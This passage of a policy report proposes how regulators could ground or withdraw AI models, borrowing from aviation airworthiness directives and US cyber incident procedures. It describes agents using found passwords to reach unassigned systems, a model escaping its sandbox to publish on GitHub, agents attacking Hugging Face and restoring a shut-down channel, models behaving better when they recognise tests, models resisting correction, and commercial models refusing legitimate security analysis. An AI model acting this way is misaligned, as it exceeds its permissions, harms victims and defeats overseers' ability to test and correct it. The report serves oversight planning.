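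*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed most of these options for developers to use on their own initiative. It also suggested capping the number of requests per hour, which slows harm without ending it. It recommended that developers decide in advance what would trigger each action and keep a list of customers who could retain access when everyone else lost it. Its precedents were models withdrawn before many customers had come to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once other businesses had built products on it.

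Developers have since used several of these tools. Google paused Gemini's image generation of people in February 2024, a fairly minor case that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites as a precedent. By summer 2026, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 worldwide and OpenAI had paused an internal model. Researchers have also built tools for single agents, such as the system in *AIR* (2026), which detects an agent's mistake, contains it, repairs the damage and writes a rule to stop it happening again.

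Agreement on when to use these tools has come more slowly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one company's policy, which allowed for removing a model from the market as a last resort but did not specify exactly what would trigger removal. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still called for playbooks, tested in exercises, on when to revoke access or return to an earlier version.

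### A worked directive

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, sells a model called Tamarack 3. Customers run it as agents and assign each agent to particular systems, such as a billing database. In one week, four customers report that agents hit an obstacle, found passwords in stored files and used them to enter systems they were not assigned to. Government testers recreate the situation and see the same behaviour in 46 of 200 runs, compared with 2 of 200 for the previous model, Tamarack 2.

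The fields in the directive below come from an airworthiness directive. A session is "unattended" if the agent can act on a computer system without a person approving each action.

| Field | Directive |
|---|---|
| Effective time | 18:00 UTC on the day of issue, for everyone. This is hour 0 |
| Applicability | Unattended sessions of Tamarack 3, of any modified version, and of any product built on either, including Larkfield's own internal use |
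| Unsafe condition | An agent that meets an obstacle may use passwords it finds to enter systems outside its assignment. Any copy with similar tools is likely to do the same, and could delete data or interrupt services |
| Required action, hour 2 | Larkfield and its cloud hosts stop starting unattended sessions |
| Required action, hour 6 | Larkfield and its cloud hosts put running sessions into a safe idle state. An agent may finish a step that would damage data if interrupted, while a person watches |
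| Required action, hour 12 | Larkfield notifies every business customer and every known holder of the weights |
| Required action, hour 24 | Anyone who runs their own copy, modified or not, stops unattended sessions. Businesses notify their own customers |
| Required action, hour 72 | Larkfield searches 30 days of records for the same behaviour and reports what it finds to the regulator and to each organisation affected |
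| Critical users | Hospitals, emergency services and utilities on a list drawn up beforehand may continue named tasks until hour 72, if the agent can reach only one system and a member of staff can stop it within five minutes |
| Alternative compliance | Tamarack 2 is acceptable if each agent can reach only the systems assigned to it. Anyone may propose another method, and the regulator answers within 24 hours |
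| Special permission | Larkfield may run unattended sessions on an isolated network to find the cause or test a fix, once an outside inspector has checked the isolation |
| Proof of compliance, hour 24 | Larkfield and its hosts supply logs of every action by an agent since hour 6, a list of all copies they hold, and a statement signed by a named officer. The regulator tries to start unattended sessions from its own accounts |
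| Duration | Interim. The directive ends at hour 336 unless a court has upheld it |
| Return to service | The regulator lifts the directive in stages after Larkfield has corrected the fault or built a barrier against it, and outside testers have checked the result |

The directive exempts ordinary chat because the hazard requires an agent that can act without supervision. It permits Tamarack 2 for much the same reason that EASA permitted earlier software for the A320. It also limits what the older model can access because that model's failure rate was 2 in 200.

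The exception for critical users would be a mistake in some emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose model gives out dangerous biological information after users find a way past its filters. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep getting the information. Nobody is trying to exploit Tamarack 3, so the exception mainly puts at risk the hospitals and utilities that ask for it.

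Proof of compliance needs more than one source. The logs come from companies that lose money while the directive lasts, so the regulator's own attempts to start a session are a useful check. Those attempts don't cover what Larkfield's staff run internally, so someone has to be inside the company to check that.

### Who has to receive the order

Cloud companies may hold their own copies of Tamarack 3, so the regulator should address the order to them as well as to Larkfield. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that companies renting out computing power can also suspend the hardware a model runs on. This is a good backstop if a customer ignores the order, provided the company knows which machines the customer is using to run the model.

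Businesses that built products on Tamarack 3 are harder to reach. Larkfield has contracts with its direct customers, but a clinic may be using a scheduling program without knowing which model it uses. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to need identity checks and data-sharing agreements to identify such users. The FAA has a similar problem identifying the owners of faulty appliances. Requiring each business to pass the notice on is slower than writing to everyone, but it doesn't depend on a complete register of users.

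Extra training could have removed the fault from a modified copy, as its holder may argue, but it could also have made the fault worse. As with modified aircraft, the order should therefore apply until the holder shows that another solution is safe. The regulator could give holders the test it used on Tamarack 3 and let them submit their results as an alternative method of compliance.

If Larkfield had published the weights, no order could reach every copy. O'Brien and colleagues left open models out of their proposal because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. A regulator could still have the main download sites remove the files, forbid cloud companies to offer the model as a service, and bar hospitals and other regulated businesses from running it unattended. It could also publish a warning so that careful users stop using the model voluntarily. These steps would help a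 good deal against an accidental hazard, since most users don't want an agent that breaks into their own systems, but they would do little against someone who wants the dangerous behaviour.

### The cost of stopping

The harm from a withdrawal depends on what people were using the model for. Hospital staff who use it to draft discharge letters can go back to typing them, but a hospital that uses it to decide which scans a doctor sees first needs extra doctors that afternoon. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in certain industries. *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of research, argues that operators should plan for manual or reduced service and coordinate with their suppliers. That plan has to include practice, because staff who have not done a job by hand for two years may no longer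 be able to do it quickly.

Software companies would mostly lose time. Their agents may write and test much of the code, so a week without them would delay that work by a week. If the model also runs inside the product they sell, their customers would lose service too.

Many customers would switch to a rival model within hours, and that model may have the same flaw. Developers train their models in similar ways, so weaknesses can appear across the industry within months. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American models. A regulator that grounds Tamarack 3 should run the same 200 tests on the likeliest replacements, preferably before it issues the order. Otherwise, customers may move to another model with the same flaw without the regulator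 knowing.

Security teams have the strongest objection to a withdrawal, because attackers keep working when defenders lose their tools. Even tightening safeguards, the mildest action, can hurt them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, which they ran on their own machines. A regulator that tightens safeguards without an exception for verified defenders may push them towards models that it can't withdraw later.

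The disruption from grounding a model is a better reason to keep orders narrow and prepare fallbacks beforehand than to leave a dangerous model running, because the organisations that depend most on that model would also be harmed most if it misbehaved.

### What is a safe idle state for a model?

An aircraft that is in the air when a grounding order arrives has to land first. A model that only answers questions is easy to ground, like a parked aircraft, because the developer can stop running it. An agent is more like an aircraft in flight. If it has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when the order arrives, shutting it down immediately may leave the company with two incomplete databases and no record of which is correct.

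*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to stop an agent that is behaving suspiciously. The operator pauses the agent's ability to act, or lets it only simulate actions, and requires a person to approve anything further. The operator also revokes temporary passwords and restricts outgoing connections, but keeps the session record so that people can see what the agent was doing.

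Someone then has to finish or undo the interrupted work, and the agent probably shouldn't do it alone. *AIR* reports that agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to fix their own mistakes without its system's structured repair steps. A business that uses agents for important work should therefore write down, for each task, where an agent can safely stop and how a person would take over. If a task has no safe stopping point, such as controlling equipment that needs constant adjustment, the business needs a second system ready to take control before it assigns the task to an agent.

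Even a fully idle model is less safe than a parked aircraft if someone can steal its weights and run them elsewhere. This hardly matters for most faults, because a thief gains little from a fault such as an agent accessing systems it shouldn't. But if the hazard is the model's ability to help build weapons, grounding it includes securing the weights.

### From a fix to a return

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the fullest account so far of how a developer brought back a paused model. OpenAI had trained an internal model to work alone for very long periods. During a test on a public benchmark, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked participants to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and published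 on GitHub.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole session rather than one action at a time and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff judged the rest to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

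This sequence is sensible, and a regulator could require something like it. But OpenAI itself decided which failures were minor. In one of them, the model connected to other machines under its user's account without a good reason, and tried but failed to connect to other employees' machines. The directive above grounds Tamarack 3 for a very similar fault.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards, so a finding that this model was safe with its new monitor would not have covered them either. A decision to return a model to service should state the conditions it applies to, and tests with the safeguards switched off should need separate permission.

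Larkfield might never find the cause of the fault, but it could still contain the consequences, as Boeing did with the 787's batteries. It could run each agent on a network where the agent can reach only its assigned systems. This barrier would be easier to inspect than a change to the weights.

If Larkfield retrains the model instead, the result is partly a new product. Replacing a sensor leaves the rest of an aircraft unchanged, but training can change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the fault. An agent trained to respect its limits might start abandoning tasks it should finish, or become worse at something nobody thought to check. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* warns that traditional tests may miss new misbehaviour in a changed model, and proposes replaying real conversations, stripped of identifying details, with the new model before release.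 Larkfield should therefore repeat its general safety tests as well as the one Tamarack 3 failed.

A staged return can then provide evidence that no laboratory test could. Suppose customers normally start a million unattended sessions a day, failures are independent, and the monitor detects every failure. The failure rates below use the earlier 95% confidence rule of 3/*n* for *n* clean sessions.

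| Stage | Sessions without a failure | Failure rate ruled out | Failures still possible during the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 600 | Above 0.5% | None outside the laboratory |
| 1% of normal use for three days | 30,000 | Above 0.01% | Up to about 150 |
| 10% of normal use for three days | 300,000 | Above 0.001% | Up to about 30 |
| Full service | Continued monitoring | Depends on how long it runs | Up to about 10 a day |

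The last column uses the highest failure rate that the previous stage could not rule out. Going straight from the laboratory to full service would risk up to 5,000 failures a day. If the monitor detects only half of all failures, each stage needs twice as many sessions for the same confidence.

The order in which customers return should depend on the hazard. Starting with approved organisations, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, makes sense if the worry is who uses the model. Tamarack 3 endangers its own users, so hospitals and power companies should come last. The first to return should be customers whose data is easy to restore and whose staff have time to watch the model.

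### When a model recognises the test

A developer can train a model on the failures that led to its grounding, so a good score afterwards may show only that the model has learned those cases. OpenAI reported that improving its model on tests drawn from real incidents also made it safer in use, but a regulator should still keep some tests secret from the developer.

A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one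 task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a model could pass an official inspection and then go back to cheating.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description moved its results in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may explain the drop for Fable 5.2, because the added sentence also told the model that the benchmark was about behaviour. A regulator could therefore keep a model grounded after a failed test for something it rarely does in ordinary work.

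Inspectors can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

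Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether researchers could detect this silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning tests in its written reasoning. The symbol showed them when the model had recognised a test. They tried three families of detection methods, without giving them any information about the symbol's meaning, and none was reliable. They consider this an easy case because their model relied on obvious clues.

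Developers measure whether their models recognize tests, but the effect of that recognition is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a significant choice. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

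A regulator can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently when tested, but cannot eliminate it. Testers can run the same task with and without clues that it is a test, and treat a large difference as a reason to distrust both results. They can also replay real sessions, although rebuilding everything an agent could reach is difficult and the agent may act differently the second time. Returning the model to service in stages avoids much of this difficulty because the sessions are real, but the model could cause actual harm, so the early stages have to be small.

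### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testers have also needed the company's permission to publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post (2026) before it appeared.

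Both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. The arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator willing to publish that could credibly report whether a fix had worked. The public might see little of the evidence, though. Anthropic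 heavily redacted METR's study of the company's research speed, published the same day. METR could at least say which kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but found the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

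Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

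The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show what would have to change before such a team could enforce a directive. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can publicly report which requests the company refused, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the team found OpenAI running such a model in violation of a directive, the team could tell OpenAI's executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

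Evaluators like these would still be valuable in an emergency, because they would already know the company's systems and could check within hours whether internal use had stopped. To use them as inspectors, Congress would have to give them a right of access that the company can't withdraw, and let them send unredacted findings directly to the regulator whatever their contracts say. The regulator should also choose which evaluator checks a fix, and should not choose one that helped the developer design it.

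## Choosing between a safety response and a cyber response

Other officials may already be treating an AI emergency as a crime by the time a regulator considers grounding the model. When an AI agent breaks into a company, the company's security staff and the police follow procedures that governments developed mainly for hackers. The regulator needs to know which parts of the problem those procedures cover.

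### What US cyber policy covers

President Obama set out the basic US procedure for responding to cyber incidents in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). It defines a cyber incident by its effects, as an event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers or the information on them. The event need not be intentional, and the directive's introduction lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity. A model that deleted a company's backups would cause a cyber incident because it would make information unavailable.

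An incident is "significant" if it will probably cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or several other interests. That test has no minimum number of deaths, so it is closer to the FAA's "unsafe condition" than to the FRONTIER Act's test of catastrophic risk.

In any cyber incident, federal agencies work on three tasks at once:

- Threat response: the FBI investigates, collects evidence, works out who is responsible and looks for ways to disrupt them.
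- Asset response: the Department of Homeland Security helps victims repair their systems and looks for others with the same or similar vulnerabilities. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now does this work.
- Intelligence support: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat and helps to weaken adversaries' capabilities.

Asset response focuses on the hazard. CISA looks for others with the same vulnerability, much as the FAA checks whether other aircraft of the same type design share a problem. But the other two tasks mostly assume an adversary. The White House put the FBI in charge of threat response because there is often at least a possibility that a foreign government is involved in a significant incident. If a model deletes backups on its own, the FBI has nobody to pursue, and intelligence officers have no foreign capability to weaken.

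PPD-41 also gives agencies no new legal powers. CISA can offer the victim help, but it can't use the directive to order a manufacturer to fix anything. Federal responders generally leave it to the affected company to notify other companies and the public, whereas the FAA writes to every affected aircraft owner it can identify. Leaving notification to the company is considerate when it has just been hacked, but it is a poor rule when thousands of others are using the same faulty product.

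The Trump administration has put more emphasis on adversaries. Its March 2026 cyber strategy treats cybersecurity as a domain of conflict and allows for diplomatic, economic and even military responses, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Record quotes the strategy's promise to "create real risk for adversaries who seek to harm us". Deterrence makes sense against a foreign intelligence service, but it can't prevent a software fault.

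The administration's policy is also partly hazard-centric. Its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for government and industry to work together to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law concludes that the administration is governing advanced AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security and related policies. If so, officials facing an AI emergency will probably turn to cyber procedures first, whether or not there is an attacker.

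### Is the 2016 procedure still in force?

*Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, explains that presidential directives remain in force under later presidents unless replaced. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reports that four people familiar with the administration's plans said it would re-examine PPD-41. There is no public sign of a replacement, although a president can keep such directives secret.

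The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which describes how agencies and companies should work together under PPD-41, also dates from 2016. CISA took comments on a new version until February 14, 2025, according to its page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. The draft, CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), warns that it isn't the government's final position. In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews still describes the 2016 plan as the existing framework and the update as a draft.

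It is less clear who would run the response to an AI emergency. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in it. In November, the head of US intelligence also became acting national cyber director (Geller, 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*). These decisions could leave the people who know most about fixing vulnerable products with less influence than the people who study foreign threats.

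### CISA can order agencies to disconnect a product

CISA has one power that resembles a grounding. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553(h), the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, can issue an emergency directive that requires civilian federal agencies to take any lawful action needed to protect their information systems. The Secretary can do this in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or incident that seriously endangers an agency's information security.

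In January 2024, hackers were exploiting two newly discovered flaws in Ivanti's remote-access devices, which employees use to connect to an office network from elsewhere. On January 19, CISA ordered agencies to apply a temporary protection, but attackers found ways around it. On January 31, CISA gave agencies until the end of the day on February 2 to disconnect all the affected products.

CISA also required agencies to reset each device to its factory settings, rebuild it with corrected software, and replace any passwords, keys and certificates it might have exposed before putting it back into service. Meanwhile, agencies had to search connected systems for intruders. The order combined repairing a product with pursuing an attacker, and agencies could begin disconnecting devices before anyone had identified the hackers.

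The Ivanti order had most of the elements of an airworthiness directive, including named products, a deadline and conditions for returning them to service, but its reach was much smaller. An airworthiness directive binds every US owner of an affected aircraft, from airlines to private individuals. CISA could bind only civilian agencies and the contractors that ran systems for them. The order didn't apply to the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, or the hospitals, banks and state governments that used the same devices. CISA could urge them to follow it but couldn't require them to, and it couldn't order Ivanti to repair the product.

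CISA could probably already use the same power against an AI model. If AI agents in one department were deleting backups, CISA could order every civilian agency to disconnect them, and reasonable suspicion would be enough. But the power covers only threats to information security, so CISA couldn't use it to withdraw a model from agencies because the model gave dangerous help with biology. Companies and the public could also keep using a model that the government had banned from its own offices.

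### CrowdStrike: a global failure without an attacker

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders. Part of the software expected 21 inputs but received 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

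CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. An AI developer could have the same problem after withdrawing a faulty model, because going back to the previous model wouldn't restore files that the faulty one had deleted.

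CrowdStrike and Microsoft led the technical repair. CISA worked with CrowdStrike, public bodies and infrastructure companies to assess the effects and support the recovery, and the White House brought federal agencies together. CISA warned that criminals were exploiting the confusion with fraudulent emails. The outage was a cyber incident under PPD-41's definition because it made millions of computers unavailable. Existing information-sharing arrangements helped even though there was no attacker.

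These arrangements worked partly because CrowdStrike wanted to withdraw the update, since its customers' computers had crashed and its mistake was obvious. An AI developer might resist withdrawing a model that works well for 99% of its customers, and CISA would have no general power to overrule it. CISA also could not have required CrowdStrike to prove, before sending another update, that it had improved its testing.

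Ambiguous failures may be getting more common. Matthews describes a recent series that included a day-long Microsoft outage, a nationwide stop on flights and disruption at banks. US officials found no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, called it a mixture of attacks and outages. She warned that companies that rush out updates may test them less thoroughly. A regulator's order to patch a dangerous model within hours could therefore cause an outage itself.

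### How aviation separates accidents from crimes

Investigators of a plane crash often begin without knowing whether it was an accident. Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, the NTSB's investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies. The FBI takes priority if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash. The Attorney General doesn't need proof or a suspect. The NTSB may continue its own investigation after the handover. If a law enforcement agency merely suspects a crime, the NTSB keeps the lead but must help preserve the evidence.

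Congress added this procedure in 2000, after problems with the investigation of TWA flight 800. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The FBI and the NTSB ran parallel investigations and clashed over who controlled the evidence. After 16 months, the FBI announced that it had found no evidence of a crime. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a tank, probably because of an electrical fault.

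A handover can also be politically difficult because it looks like an accusation. When EgyptAir flight 990 crashed in 1999, the NTSB considered giving the case to the FBI because early evidence suggested that one of the pilots had acted deliberately. Egypt objected, and the NTSB kept the case. It found that the pilot's actions had caused the crash but didn't determine the reason for them.

The most important point for AI is that the FAA can ground an aircraft no matter who leads the investigation. It can issue an airworthiness directive while the FBI is looking for a bomber, and keep the directive in force if there turns out to be no bomber.

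### A handover that works in both directions

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why AI needs a similar arrangement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know which model had carried it out. It thought the attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight model. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

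During those five days, a cyber response was right. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords. No regulator could have grounded the model because nobody outside OpenAI knew which model to ground. Once OpenAI had identified it, the most urgent questions were about how OpenAI had trained and supervised its agents. A safety investigator would have been better placed than the FBI to answer them.

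An aviation investigation passes from the safety board to the police if evidence of a crime emerges. AI investigations will often need to go the other way, because the first person to notice an accident may be a victim who sees a burglary. A workable law could have four parts:

1. CISA and the FBI respond to a suspected attack as they do now. CISA also sends technical details to the large AI developers, which must search their records for a match within a day.
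2. If the records suggest that a model acted without anyone directing it to attack, an independent safety investigator takes the lead.
3. The FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General finds reasonable signs that someone deliberately directed the attack, stole the model or tampered with its training. The safety investigator continues to study the model.
4. An order that restricts the model stays in force through any handover, until the regulator lifts it.

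A duty to search would have helped in July, since Hugging Face had detailed records of the attack and OpenAI had records of its agents. The law would also need to settle disputes over secrecy. Police may want to leave a stolen password working for a day to watch who uses it, while a safety regulator wants to warn every customer immediately. The regulator could agree to a short delay if few people are at risk, but it should refuse if the model is still causing serious harm, because catching one offender isn't worth exposing thousands of people to the same fault.

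### Five cases under each procedure

The table assumes that Commerce has the authority the FRONTIER Act would give it.

| Case | Safety procedure: first action and lead | What it would miss | Cyber procedure: first action and lead | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers report a jailbreak | Commerce has the developer reproduce it and tighten the safeguard | People who have already used it | CISA coordinates the report with the developer and warns likely targets | Dangerous answers that threaten no computer, such as help with a biological weapon |
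| Agents intrude on outsiders unprompted | Commerce stops all copies that run with similar tools | Stolen passwords and hidden access in the victims' systems | The FBI looks for the intruder while CISA helps the victims | Copies of the same model that have not attacked anyone yet |
| Someone steals the weights | Commerce checks the security of the remaining copies | The thief's copy, which no order will reach | The FBI traces the thief while CISA helps the developer secure its network | Jailbreaks that the thief discovers by studying the weights and then uses on the public service |
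| A developer releases a faulty update | Commerce orders a return to the previous version | Sabotage that looks like a mistake | CISA gathers reports of damage and shares repair instructions | A developer that refuses to withdraw the update |
| A model resists correction | Commerce has the developer cut the model's outside connections, then stop it | Copies that the model has already made elsewhere | The developer's security staff isolate the model and keep its records, with CISA's help | The training that caused the behaviour, which the next model may share |

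Stolen weights are the strongest case for putting the FBI in charge. If Commerce grounded the public version, honest customers would lose the model and the thief would keep it. The regulator would still have some work to do, because someone who holds the weights can test millions of prompts without the developer's monitoring staff noticing, and some of the prompts that get past the safeguards may work on the public version too. The developer should therefore test and probably strengthen its safeguards after a theft, even if it never finds the thief.

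Officials may treat the jailbreak as a cyber incident if it helps people break into computers, because PPD-41's definition can include a vulnerability that nobody has exploited. But the main job is to repair a safeguard, which the developer can do without knowing who, if anyone, has used the jailbreak. The FBI should become involved if the records show that somebody used it to cause harm.

A faulty update is harder to classify because sabotage can look exactly like a mistake. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network-management software, and thousands of customers installed them as routine maintenance. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions, which was the right response whether the cause was sabotage or a programming mistake. Three days later, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a joint group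 to respond to the hack, which a Russian intelligence service had reportedly carried out (Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack*).

When agents intrude on outsiders, the safety response and the cyber response protect different people. Security experts interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) mostly said that autonomous agents had not made existing security procedures obsolete. The agents had used familiar techniques, such as stealing passwords and moving between connected systems. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress expected an attack by agents to play out much like one by a human hacker.

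The victim of an attack has to do the same things whoever broke in, which is a good argument against replacing the cyber response. But when the attacker is an AI model, the victim can't inspect its training or stop its other copies. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A safety regulator with access to OpenAI's records could have acted during those two months, when Hugging Face had no incident to respond to.

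### What if the model behaves like an adversary?

The most serious objection to the aviation template is that a capable model, unlike a cracked engine mount, may detect an investigation, hide what it is doing and look for a way around a restriction. Treating it as a defective product could make officials too slow and too trusting.

The July attack supports this objection, because a regulator that had closed the agents' first message board and declared the hazard removed would have been wrong. Nextgov/FCW reports that OpenAI's engineers told security conferences that the agents had found a way to bring the board back after staff shut it down. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face found that the attackers' control system moved itself between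 public services, and Hugging Face's analysts had to separate real damage from decoy activity.

Speed is just as important. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and the Washington Examiner reports that the agents attacked it over six days. If the events were spread evenly over those 144 hours, that would be about 118 an hour, or one every 30 seconds. The FAA's distribution office has 24 hours to send out an emergency directive:

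17,000 ÷ 144 × 24 ≈ 2,833

Agents working at that rate could take nearly 3,000 actions before the last recipient opened the email. They could take about 700 even in the six hours that the invented Tamarack 3 directive allowed for putting running sessions into a safe idle state. Six hours is reasonable for an agent that misuses passwords when it meets an obstacle, but much too long for one that is trying to copy itself to another machine.

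A regulator can answer much of this objection by borrowing security techniques. If a model may be hiding something, its developer should cut its outside connections first and tell people afterwards. Staff should discuss the response on systems the model can't read, keep records where it can't change them, and use a different model to analyse the evidence. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of the security company Xage, told Nextgov/FCW that organisations should limit agents with separate technical controls, because agents can bypass instructions. These controls work against both accidents and deliberate evasion, so staff can install them before deciding which they face.

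Other parts of the adversary-centric response are much less useful against a model. The government can't imprison a model or impose sanctions on it. Identifying the model may be essential, but the purpose is to find its other copies, as it would be with a defective part. It also seems unwise to base an emergency plan on deterrence, which might even make things worse. If developers retrain a model each time they catch it misbehaving, they may teach it to avoid being caught.

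Developers also have an advantage over a hosted model that they don't have over a human hacker, because the model runs on machines that they or their partners control and can turn off. Turning those machines off before the model escapes both removes the dangerous condition and stops the adversary. A safety regulator should therefore still lead, using security methods, while all copies are under the developer's control.

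If a model copies itself to someone else's computers, officials have to find the copies, warn the computers' owners and perhaps ask foreign governments for help. The FBI and CISA should take over the search, even if no human directed the model, because they have experience tracing criminals' hidden networks of infected machines. A law that copied aviation's handover rule exactly would prevent this, because the FBI's priority under that rule depends on signs of an intentional criminal act, and it isn't clear that a model can commit one. An AI law should instead let the FBI and CISA lead once a copy is outside its developer's control.

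The hardest decision comes before anyone knows whether a copy of the model has escaped. Waiting for proof could give it time to spread, but treating every strange action as an escape would shut down useful systems over ordinary bugs. The least disruptive precaution is to disconnect the model from outside networks for a few hours while staff check for copies of its weights elsewhere. Most users would see only a short outage, whereas an escaped model might be impossible to recall.

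### Nuclear regulation as a rival template

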